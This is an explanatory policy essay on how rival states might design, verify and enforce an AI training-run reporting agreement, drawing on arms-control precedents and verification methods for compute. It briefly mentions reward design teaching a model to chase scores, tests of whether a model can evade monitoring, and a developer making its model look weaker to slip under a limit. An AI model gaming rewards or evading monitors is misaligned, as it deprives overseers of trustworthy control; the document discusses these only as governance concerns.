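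### Perplexity as a limit

A quantity can be measurable and still be a poor thing to limit. Two American AI companies argued about one such measure in late 2026. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They suggested perplexity as the measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that month in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

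Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. As the model reads, it gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Let p₁ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the one that came second, and so on for N tokens. Then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. Researchers also call this score the loss. They usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text.

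Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities to emerge at about 0.68 to 0.70. Under his proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

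This looks like a good anchor for a treaty. It is a number, no country's law defines it, and it has stayed useful while many tests of AI ability have become too easy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he objected that the measure takes no account of reinforcement learning. In that later stage, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

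| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable model. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan regards loss as a guide to the least a model can do, but not to the most.

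A limit could also change how developers work. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Pachocki acknowledges most of these weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing companies that test on different data. OpenAI's scores come from its own internal code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the score also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Friendly companies might solve this by agreeing on a common test, but rival states would still have to worry about cheating. Because the limit applies to models that predict too well, a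 developer could cheat simply by making its model look worse at predicting than it was, and B could not easily discover this unless it ran the model itself.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability scores taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outside auditors working in the laboratories. He would also delay the use of a new model to build its successor. B would learn much more from these measures than from perplexity, but most require access to the models, which rival states would be reluctant to give.

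For A and B, a count of operations is still the better basis for a threshold, because it can include reinforcement learning and because the operations leave physical traces in chips and electricity use. They should revise the threshold often and use it to decide which runs to report, but they should not assume that a run below it is safe.

### Results, methods and shared words

Fixing the quantity does not ensure that A can still collect it. The plutonium agreement tied each country to a method of disposal, and when the American method became too expensive, the United States needed Russia's written consent to switch to the cheaper one. Under a duty of result, the agreement instead states what the partner must receive and lists several acceptable ways to provide it.

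A could promise to tell B how many operations each large run used, to within 20 per cent. It might get the figures from company filings, data centres' logs of chip use or electricity records. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and 97 gigawatt-hours, which is what a 100-megawatt supply delivers in 40 days. Electricity records would show that a data centre could have done such a run, but not whether it was serving customers instead. Logs of chip use would come closer to the promised accuracy.

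The negotiators would have to agree in advance how accurate a substitute must be, which is difficult when the methods are new. A could also abuse its choice by switching to whichever method revealed least. B would have some protection if A had to use both the old and new methods for one quarter, so that B could compare the results. For a method outside the list, the agreement could treat B's silence for 60 days as consent. A would then have to ask, which the United States never formally did, and B could not leave the question open for years.

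A definitions annex addresses disputes about meaning. It works best with examples, because two governments can agree on a general phrase while imagining different cases. A and B could have prevented their argument about the word "run" by stating in the annex that two rounds of training on the same model, each under the threshold, count as one run.

The definitions should be in one joint text, not two readouts. A joint text can record disagreement, though some leaders avoid one because they cannot agree on everything. In their Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States and China set out their opposing views on several subjects, including Taiwan, in separate paragraphs. The two language versions of a joint text can still differ in meaning. In the English text of the two countries' 1979 communiqué, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, while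 the Chinese text uses 承认, a word closer to "recognises".

Joint definitions take time to negotiate, and they may expose a disagreement that both leaders would rather hide. They also need updating, which gives each side a chance to obstruct. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who coordinate controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology, decide by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports accusations that Russia blocked updates to the arrangement's control lists. A and B could avoid this by agreeing on a default, such as a threshold that falls automatically each year unless both choose to keep it unchanged.

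### What a warning is worth

A change notice helps B distinguish an honest change from a violation, provided honest governments give notice more often than cheats do. In the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, the open, changeable state produced 44 interruptions in a hundred quarters, 8 of them from violations.

Now suppose that honest governments announce 90 per cent of their interruptions in advance, and that violators announce only 20 per cent.

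| Interruptions per 100 quarters | Announced | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| From innocent changes | 32.4 | 3.6 |
| From violations | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Chance of a violation | 5% | 64% |

Without notices, the chance that a violation had caused an interruption was 18 per cent each time, so B made 36 false charges if its threshold for accusing was 10 per cent. With notices, it would accuse only after unannounced interruptions and make about four false charges. With a threshold of 25 per cent, B accused nobody without notices, but with them it would catch 6.4 of the eight violations that caused interruptions.

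But violators can send notices too. If they also announce 90 per cent of their interruptions, the chance of a violation returns to 18 per cent with or without a notice. A notice stops reassuring the stricter B once violators announce more than 45 per cent of their interruptions. Violators would probably learn to do this within a few years, since they lose nothing by it.

A notice therefore needs to place some burden on the sender or come with an inspection. Suppose each notice allows B to inspect, and inspections find 70 per cent of violations and never raise a false alarm. Even if violators announce interruptions as often as honest governments do, the chance of a violation after an announced interruption and a clean inspection is only 6 per cent. If inspections found fewer than half of violations, the stricter B would still be inclined to accuse after a clean one.

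An open state would bear most of this burden. An honest open state would announce interruptions in 36 of every 100 quarters, compared with fewer than five for the closed, steady state in the earlier calculation. The United States would probably object to being inspected more often because it held more elections. Limiting each inspection to the logs of one data centre would make the rule easier to accept, but inspectors would catch fewer violations.

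The notice must also be early and specific enough to be useful. A president who revokes an order on the first day in office can't warn anyone 90 days ahead, so the agreement should require the old reporting to continue during the notice period. A court ruling or government shutdown may make this impossible, in which case A should have to give written notice within a few days. Each notice should name the measure, its date and its effect on the reports. Otherwise A could send a vague warning every quarter and use it to excuse any interruption.

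The other state will usually have questions. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a partner's concern and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft is modelled on, allows up to ten days, but the drafters considered that too slow for AI.

### Pausing under an escape clause

A government may want to keep an agreement but face so much pressure at home that it can't comply for a while. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued that states which cannot predict domestic pressure do better with an escape clause in their trade agreements, provided that using it carries a penalty. The penalty discourages governments from using the clause routinely, and accepting it assures their partners that they value future cooperation.

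Suppose, using invented numbers, that reporting would cause A's government 2 units of political trouble in an ordinary quarter and 25 in a crisis, and that losing the agreement would cause it 20. Without an escape clause, A reports in ordinary quarters and breaks the agreement in a crisis. If the agreement lets A suspend its reports for a penalty of 8 units, A still reports in ordinary quarters, but in a crisis it suspends them and the agreement survives. If the penalty were 1, A would suspend its reports every quarter, and if it were above 20, A would never use the clause.

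Trade negotiators have found it hard to decide how much a country should give up in return for using an escape clause. Under the original world trade rules of 1947, a country could restrict a damaging surge of imports, but exporting countries could respond with restrictions of equal value. Many governments avoided the clause and instead pressed foreign producers to limit their exports "voluntarily". In 1995 the new World Trade Organization banned those arrangements and made the clause easier to use, mostly by requiring exporting countries to wait three years before responding. In March 2002 President George W. Bush used the clause to impose tariffs protecting American steelmakers. The organisation's judges found that the United States had not met the conditions, but the tariffs lasted about twenty months before Bush lifted them.

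Secret training runs make the abuse worse, because a cheating government might need only two quarters without reports to complete one. Compensation would not deter a government that valued the run more than the money. Suspension should therefore carry a condition that burdens a cheating government more than an honest one. The agreement could require A to preserve its records during the suspension, hand them over afterwards and let B inspect a data centre that B chooses. An honest A would lose some privacy and staff time, while a cheating A would have to forge several months of consistent logs.

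### Expiry, renewal and exit

If an agreement has an end date, a new government can let it expire without breaching it. Barbara Koremenos argued in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001) that states limit an agreement's duration when they are unsure who will gain most from it, so that they can learn from experience and renegotiate. Her main example was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. American and Soviet negotiators wanted it to last indefinitely, but Italy and other states without nuclear weapons did not want to renounce them permanently under an untested treaty. They compromised on 25 years, and in 1995 the members made the treaty permanent.

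Expiry dates carry risks too. Finke points out that companies confident that a limit would end would prepare to grow as soon as it lapsed, and that everyone with an interest in the decision would know exactly when to lobby. The date can also fall too soon after a change of government for the new leader to review the agreement. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire on 5 February 2021, sixteen days after Joe Biden became president. Biden wanted to extend it and did so in time, but a president who needed a few months to decide would have lost the treaty.

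Finke surveyed the exit terms of eight treaties or pairs of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None set out the conditions in the world that would end its restrictions. The terms mainly covered states that wanted to leave early. An AI limit needs rules for both cases, since most of its supporters want it only until AI is safer to develop.

He judged possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training by four criteria, in order of importance: whether the condition tracks a fall in the risks, leaves governments enough freedom, is easy to verify and has worked in earlier treaties. A fixed end date does well on verification and precedent but badly on tracking risk. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks risk best, but governments would find it harder to agree that there had been enough progress.

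Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions within the five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. Any five-year period includes at least one American presidential inauguration, so the agreement would have to survive a possible change of government. A new government could also end the agreement by refusing to extend it.

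| | Finke's recommendation | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, with a possible extension of two | Unlimited |
| Review | A new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limit, and the parties must agree | A conference every three years; the executive council amends the text by consensus |
| Grounds for leaving early | Extraordinary circumstances | Extraordinary events that jeopardise the country's supreme interests |
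| Exit notice | Four months | Twelve months |
| Duties of a state that leaves | He proposes none | Give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |

The two notice periods address different risks. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement could suddenly get enough chips to catch up. He bases his four-month period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would not allow early withdrawal.

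Scher and colleagues worry that if one state leaves the agreement, others might follow it into an AI race. Under their proposal, inspectors would have twelve months before the withdrawal takes effect to certify that the state can no longer train dangerous systems. Even after leaving, the state could face sabotage or military strikes if credible evidence showed it was trying to build superintelligence.

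A new government that merely disliked the treaty would have to surrender an enormous amount of its companies' property to leave lawfully. It might instead stay in and cheat, or stop performing without giving notice. A requirement this severe makes sense if, as Scher and colleagues believe, one departure could cause a catastrophe. It would be out of proportion for a promise to exchange reports, and it would discourage the formal notice that B needs.

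Both proposals let a state leave because of extraordinary events, and clauses like these usually let the state judge its own reasons for leaving. An election is hardly extraordinary, but a new president can always describe some foreign development as a threat. States can also manipulate the notice period. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 it announced again that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. A drafter can prevent this by stating that a withdrawn notice never counts towards a later one.

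The departing state should also have to keep supplying records until its notice expires, and the same duty should apply during a suspension. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, both countries said they would respect its limits on warheads and launchers. But Wasil and colleagues note that without the treaty's verification measures, each found it harder to confirm that the other was doing so. Four months of notice would always include the end of at least one quarter, so B would get one or two more reports from A. A could still start a forbidden run on its last day under the agreement, when B could only prepare for it.

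### Small steps and domestic statutes

Matched steps limit how much either side can lose when the other changes course. If A and B exchange reports every quarter, and each sends its next report only after receiving the other's last one, B loses three months of information if A suddenly reverses course. B would lose far more if it had opened all its data centres in return for a promise of reports over ten years. Scher and colleagues also propose building up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

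Small steps can also be taken quickly. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev answered with similar measures eight days later. The Soviet Union collapsed that December, but Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, renewed the promises within weeks. The promises included no inspections, so when American officials later complained that Russia had not fully kept its side, neither government could prove its case from shared records.

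Each extra step also creates another chance for an honest mistake. If one missed report ended the exchange, an open state would rarely get through a year. So if A misses a report, B should pause its own next report and resume when A catches up. Steps also don't help with something a state can't take back, such as the weights of a finished model.

A domestic statute makes the arrangement harder to reverse, because an American president can't repeal it alone. The Senate's 1988 condition, which limited how presidents could reinterpret a treaty, gave similar protection. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require each member to pass the laws needed to punish forbidden research and to assign a domestic agency to impose the penalties.

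Legislatures may add exceptions, though. The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and it barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Statutes are also slow to amend, so a statute should contain the duty to keep records and leave technical figures to the agreement. A Chinese statute offers less assurance than an American one, because the Communist Party's leaders control the legislature that would have to repeal it.

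### The reporting promise, redrafted

A and B could use most of these devices in a document of two or three pages.

| Subject | First version | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Report runs above 10^26 operations every quarter | Report them whatever domestic law provides, and send a report of zero if there were none |
| Meaning of "run" | Undefined | All operations spent on a model and its later versions, including reinforcement learning |
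| Threshold | Fixed | Falls to a third each year unless both states agree otherwise |
| Method | Each state's choice | Company filings or data-centre logs, with electricity records as a check; one quarter of overlap after a switch |
| Change notice | None | 90 days, naming the measure, its date and its effect; reports continue meanwhile, and the partner may check one data centre's logs |
| Escape | None | Up to two quarters in any three years; the state then hands over the missing records and the partner checks a data centre of its choice |
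| Duration | Not stated | Three years, renewable, ending at least six months away from any scheduled change of government |
| Exit | Not stated | Four months' notice, with reports for the whole period; a withdrawn notice does not count later |
| Domestic law | Executive order in A | Before the first exchange, each state passes a law that makes companies keep training logs for five years |

Suppose A's new president again revokes the reporting order on the first day in office. The statute still requires companies to keep their logs, and A still owes B a report. If the president objects to the paperwork, A can give notice and switch from company filings to data-centre logs. If the administration needs time to reorganise the ministry, it can suspend the reports and deliver them later. If it wants to end the exchange, it can give four months' notice and send the last one or two reports. If A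 stops reporting without using any of these options, B will have good grounds to allege a breach, and A will find it hard to explain why it didn't use them.

The redraft might also make A's president more likely to object. After six quarters the threshold would have fallen to about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, so more companies would have to file figures. B might accept a slower fall to keep A in the agreement, even though the threshold would then miss some efficient but powerful models.

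A state determined to cheat could still give notice correctly, let B check the logs of a declared data centre and train its model in an undeclared one. None of these clauses would reveal that site, so B would need satellite images, chip records or an insider to find it.

The United States and China are unlikely to accept the whole redraft soon, since Trump has ruled out slowing or sharing American AI and China distrusts intrusive inspections outside a binding treaty. But they could include several of its clauses in a political commitment. For the incident channel, they could publish one definition with examples, send a regular message even when they have nothing to report, and promise 90 days' warning before the office that answers the channel closes or changes its duties. Each message would reveal little about either country's models. Without inspections, however, the warnings would become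 less informative once a government that wanted to hide an incident learned to send them too.

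## Finding facts and settling disputes

Even if A and B draft their agreement carefully, B will sometimes have to find out what A has done and decide whether to call it a breach. Governments often do both at once and in public, as Trump did when he wrote that China had "totally violated" the Geneva truce. A standing procedure requires them to establish the facts before deciding whether there was a breach.

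### Why facts and verdicts belong apart

The IAEA checks whether states keep their nuclear promises, but it mostly leaves enforcement to governments. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish between detecting a violation of an AI agreement and responding to it.

An accused government has more reason to open its records to a team of engineers if the team can't rule that it broke the agreement. Governments also gain less by pressuring people who only report measurements. And, like the IAEA's figures on Iran, the measurements stay useful when governments disagree about whether there was a breach.

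Questions of fact can't always be separated from questions about what the agreement means. If a company trained one model in two rounds that exceed the threshold only when added together, engineers can't count A's large runs until the governments settle what "run" means. The engineers should report the size and date of each round and leave the count to others.

### From the first question to the response

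A and B could add a procedure like this one to their agreement. The deadlines are illustrative.

1. B asks A privately about a specific fact, such as a missing report.
2. A acknowledges the question within two days and answers it within seven, with documents.
3. If the answer leaves the question open, A hands over data or admits visitors by day 14.
4. A neutral team writes down what happened by day 21, including anything it could not establish.
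5. The two governments meet in a joint commission and classify the event by day 28.
6. B chooses a response that fits the classification.

Asking in private lets A correct a mistake without seeming to give in to a rival, and lets B drop a question that turns out to be silly. But legislators and allies may suspect the two governments of hiding violations, so the agreement should let them read the team's findings after a fixed time.

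Rivals will struggle to agree on who is neutral. Baker and colleagues expect states to trust a third party's good faith more easily than a rival's, but a third party takes longer to set up and lacks a major power's intelligence capabilities. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. A and B could instead name two engineers each and let those four choose a fifth from a third country. The team should be able to issue its findings without A's consent, because otherwise A could block any it disliked.

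| Classification | When it applies | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Notified change | A gave a proper change notice and did what it announced | None, or talks about new terms |
| Inability | A tried to perform and lacked the staff, money or data | A new date, and help if B can offer it |
| Unresolved question | The facts are incomplete, or the two states read a term differently | More access, or a temporary rule on the meaning |
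| Breach | A owed performance, and nothing in the agreement covers the failure | B withholds matching performance, and does more if the breach continues |

The law seldom excuses a state because it was unable to comply, but a penalty won't supply the staff it lacked. If the governments can't agree on how to classify what happened, each can publish its own classification and reasons alongside the same findings, so that outsiders at least know what the disagreement is about.

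Baker and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses to evidence that remains ambiguous. The verifying state asks for clarification, then investigates the suspicious site or company more closely, then asks to use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, it can demand that the other state switch off some of its computing clusters during the investigation. It can also impose a partial penalty, so that a rival can't commit a serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones.

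### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to deal with questions about their first arms control agreements, including the ABM Treaty. Their delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year and kept the proceedings private.

In the 1970s the commission settled several disputes without either side admitting guilt. The Soviet Union complained that the United States was covering its missile silos with large shelters, which hid them from satellites. The Americans said the shelters protected construction work from bad weather, but in 1977 they made them much smaller. In 1975 the Americans complained that the Soviets had used an air-defence radar during missile tests, which the ABM Treaty might forbid. The Soviets denied doing anything wrong, and the activity soon stopped.

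A case from 1976 is closer to State A's. The Soviet Union was allowed to put missiles on new submarines if it dismantled old launchers on land, but it fell behind on the dismantling. Its delegation admitted in the commission that 41 launchers were overdue, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed that no more of the new submarines would begin sea trials until then. The Soviets kept both promises. The delay was in effect classified as inability, and the ban on sea trials stopped the Soviets from gaining by it.

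The commission failed to settle a dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which American satellites discovered in 1983. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space. President Reagan publicly accused them of a violation in January 1984, and American congressmen visited the site in 1987, but the Soviet government did not admit the breach until 1989.

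The earlier disputes were easier to settle because the accused side could fix the problem with little effort, whereas fixing the one at Krasnoyarsk meant tearing down an enormous building. Both governments also wanted arms control to succeed in the mid-1970s, which may explain the commission's record just as well as its design does.

### New START's commission

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had its own joint commission, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The treaty produced far more evidence than the agreements of the 1970s. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, and the commission had met 19 times, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

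One long quarrel over New START began with facts that hardly anyone disputed. To get below the treaty's limits, the United States disabled 56 launch tubes, four on each of its 14 Trident submarines, and converted 41 B-52H bombers to non-nuclear use. The analyst Pavel Podvig explains in *New START controversies* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2018) that the Americans apparently removed the gas generators that eject a missile from its tube and bolted the tube covers shut.

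Russia objected that the United States could undo the conversions. The Americans replied that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russian inspectors could check the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted. The treaty did require that the other side be able to "confirm" the results of a conversion. If the procedure was ambiguous, the converting state had to demonstrate it, but the other side did not have to be convinced. Podvig at first thought that Russia probably had a point. He then found that the treaty's protocol listed several permitted procedures, and that removing a gas generator seemed to be one of them, so he decided that Russia's case was weaker than he had thought but still had some merit.

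The two governments also argued about four "training silos". The treaty counted any "full-scale" silo launcher used for training, and the Americans said a replica that could not launch a missile was not full-scale. Podvig largely agreed with the Americans, but noted that the United States had reported the same silos under an earlier treaty. He thought a visit could settle the matter, since one air base had offered public tours of its training silo.

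In 2017 the US and Russian governments considered issuing a joint statement that they agreed to disagree about the conversions, but never did. Russia sent its complaint to the US Congress in a letter while talks in the commission continued, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty*. The two countries still extended the treaty in 2021, but Russia kept the grievance for later use.

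The dispute over inspections did more damage. Both governments had paused inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19. In August 2022 the United States announced that it would inspect a Russian site, and Russia responded by exempting all its sites from inspection. It said that American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. Washington denied this and argued that the treaty allowed exemptions only for particular problems at particular sites. A neutral team could have found out in days whether a Russian inspector could get a visa and a flight.

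The commission was due to meet in Cairo that November to discuss inspections. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that Russia called off the session shortly beforehand, saying the decision had come from "the political level". The treaty required a session within 45 days of the requested date, and Russia refused to hold one.

In January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach of New START for refusing inspections and for refusing to meet. Putin suspended Russia's participation on 21 February. His government cited American hostility as a fundamental change of circumstances and accused the United States of exceeding the treaty's numerical limits. Putin's conditions for returning were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms control talks, which would not have resolved practical obstacles to inspections such as visas.

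The American response was gradual and easy to reverse. In March the United States withheld its twice-yearly data, in May it published its totals anyway, and in June it stopped sending daily notifications. None of this brought Russia back. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* points out that both countries lost the treaty's own commission as a place to pursue their complaints. Russia could have continued to raise the conversions there, and the United States could have asked about new kinds of Russian weapons, a subject the treaty specifically referred to that body.

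Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. After that the United States had to estimate the number. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department had high confidence that Russia did not greatly exceed the limit in 2024, but said it may have exceeded it slightly during parts of the year. The department called this a "serious compliance concern" and kept it separate from its findings that Russia broke its duties on inspections, data and meetings. Keeping them separate was good practice, even for an accuser, because it let Congress see which charges rested on known facts.

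The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with these disputes unsettled. Its commission could do nothing once one of its two members stayed away. A and B should therefore agree in advance that the neutral team will report on schedule whether or not both governments cooperate.

### A state that reports its own failure

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a gentler procedure. One state can complain about another, and the treaty's secretariat can raise a case, but a state can also report itself if it can't comply despite its best efforts. A committee of ten member states looks for a friendly solution, and the full membership can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty.

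In 1995 Russia and several of its neighbours warned that they could not meet their treaty's 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs, a family of chemicals used in refrigeration. The other members asked for a timetable and regular data, and linked foreign aid to progress. Russia objected to restrictions on its exports, but it accepted the aid and closed its CFC factories at the end of 2000, about five years late. Despite the delay, the procedure kept Russia in the treaty and reporting data.

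States will report themselves only if they expect to lose less by confessing than by staying silent. If state A loses 2 units by reporting itself and 10 by getting caught, it does better to confess whenever it thinks the chance of getting caught is above one in five. A state that cheated could exploit this by claiming it was unable to comply, so the Montreal committee asks for data and a timetable along with the apology.

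Self-reporting did not uncover a later violation that nobody had an interest in confessing. In 2018 scientists discovered from air samples that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for years, though no government had reported it. In 2019 another team traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell as China tightened enforcement. A training run releases nothing that scientists in another country could sample, so a self-reporting procedure for AI would need other evidence to check the reports against.

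### Records that a state cannot quietly rewrite

The simplest technical aid is a sealed declaration, made with a hash function. The function turns any text or file into a short string of characters, and even the slightest change to the input produces a completely different string. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the text "2" gives a string beginning d4735e3a, and "3" gives one beginning 4e074085.

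Suppose A did two large training runs this quarter and doesn't want to disclose the number yet. It sends B the string for "2". If A says a year later that there were three, B can compute the string for "3" and see that it doesn't match. The date B received the string shows that A had made its record by then. But B could also find out how many runs there were by computing the strings for 0, 1, 2 and 3 until one matched. A should therefore add a long random number to the record before sealing it, and reveal that number when it opens the record.

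Companies can protect a whole log in the same way. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so deleting or altering an entry breaks every link after it.

A seal shows that a record hasn't changed since it was sealed, but the record could have been false from the start. Still, a state that wanted to cheat would have to falsify the record before it knew what B would ask, and then keep the lie consistent with electricity bills and its engineers' memories. Sealing would be especially useful after a policy reversal, because if companies in A kept sealing their logs after the reports stopped, A could open them later to show that it had hidden nothing.

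### Six ways to check what the chips did

Sealed logs need checking against something the company does not control. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to detect a violation, each of which could in principle work without the others.

| Approach | What it could reveal | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden or falsely declared runs that staff know about | Ready to set up; effectiveness unclear |
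| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Ready to set up; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret orders | In use already; hard for other countries to check |
| Sensors beside chips | Power use that the declared work doesn't explain | Could fit existing chips; technical problems unsolved |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Data traffic that doesn't match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
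| Security features inside chips | Which code and data produced a model | Partly available; probably not secure against a state |

Sensors work best when the verifying state also re-runs parts of a declared training run. It picks random pieces, repeats them on computers it trusts and compares the results. The sensors then help it check that the declared work accounts for nearly all the power the chips used, though a small undeclared run could fall within the margin of error. Taps on the cables give more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's data traffic that doesn't depend on a processor both sides trust. This would produce raw evidence, which somebody would still have to compare with A's declarations and the rules.

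Features inside the chips could be the most precise, because the chip would sign a record of what it ran, but they are also the hardest to trust. Baker and colleagues found that researchers with small budgets had repeatedly broken the security of leading companies' hardware, and that manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in a finished chip. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

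Whistleblowers can report violations without new equipment, but they need protection. An employee under surveillance can't safely send an email, so Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant staff to a building secured by the verifying state. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could tell who had talked. The two states would agree beforehand on what employees may disclose, to keep the visits from being used to steal models. Large projects have many potential whistleblowers. Google, for example, listed 1,254 contributors to its first Gemini models. A government could still pick a small, loyal team for a secret training run, and as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know what a company is training.

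Of the three groups that Shih and colleagues use, oversight is the most natural fit for interviews and whistleblowers, proof for sealed records and re-running, and infrastructure for sensors and chip features. Oversight is the most mature because states have long experience of it. Sealing a file is also routine, but proving that an entire training run happened as declared is not. Infrastructure needs the most new engineering.

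Estimates of how long that engineering would take vary widely. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that inspectors could start counting chips at once, that a secure device beside each chip might take one to two years to develop and another year to install, and that chips able to report their own location would take two to four years. Two years later, Shih and colleagues still describe a field that needs research and testing, so these estimates are better read as time from the start of a serious effort. Experts whom the UN consulted gave estimates ranging from two years to never for hardware that rival states could rely on. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses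 them and for what. They designed these methods for export controls but think they could later help to monitor agreements.

Scher and Thiergart point out that more access can often replace missing technology, so a state that can't yet prove something with cryptography can let people in to look.

Even perfect records would not settle whether a state had complied. A log could prove that a data centre trained one model from 3 May to 12 June and used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but whether A's new president was allowed to stop reporting such runs would still depend on the agreement's text and on any notice that A gave.

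### Who controls the devices

A state that lets a rival's equipment into its data centres may reasonably fear that the equipment will be used for spying or sabotage. Some proposals would make chips slow down or stop unless they regularly received permission from the verifying state. If B issued the permissions, B could shut down A's AI industry in a crisis. China's internet regulator was worried about a hidden switch of this kind when it summoned Nvidia over the H20.

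Baker and colleagues suggest that A could issue the permissions to its own chips while B only watched. B would learn how many chips were running but could not stop them. For sensors and taps, they recommend simple, published designs that are the same in both countries, and random samples that A's engineers could take apart. The devices would have no internet connection, and inspectors would read them on site with A's staff present.

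Dong wants both countries to design the checks together, objecting that what Washington calls AI safety relies mainly on standards that American institutions wrote for American products. The objection is partly about trade, but joint design would also help American inspectors, because China would find it harder to reject a result from a device its own engineers had helped to build.

### Giving a cheater time

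A six-step, 28-day procedure could help a state that is cheating. By the earlier figures, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 40 days on a 100-megawatt supply. If A were cheating and had started the run two weeks before B's first question, it would finish at about the time the two governments met to classify the event. With a gigawatt, the run would take only four days, which is faster than any diplomatic procedure.

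Interim safeguards can begin before a verdict, as the Soviet promise about sea trials did. A would have to preserve every log from the first day. If its answer on day 7 left the question open, it would also have to pause the suspicious cluster. A pause is expensive if A is honest. The 100-megawatt site holds about 72,000 chips, so at $2 per chip per hour, ten idle days would cost about $35 million.

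Scher and Thiergart describe a possible cheaper safeguard, in which technicians divide the cluster into small groups of chips, perhaps 128 in each, and restrict the connections between groups. The chips can still answer customers' questions, which takes little data, but they can't efficiently train one large model together. Cameras and inspectors could confirm the arrangement without seeing any code.

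These measures cover only the sites B knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* relies on a single analysis for its claim that a state could detect a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips. A facility of that size would need more than nine months for a run of 10^26 operations, so a 28-day procedure would matter much less there than the difficulty of finding it. Several smaller sites working together could finish the run faster and be harder to find.

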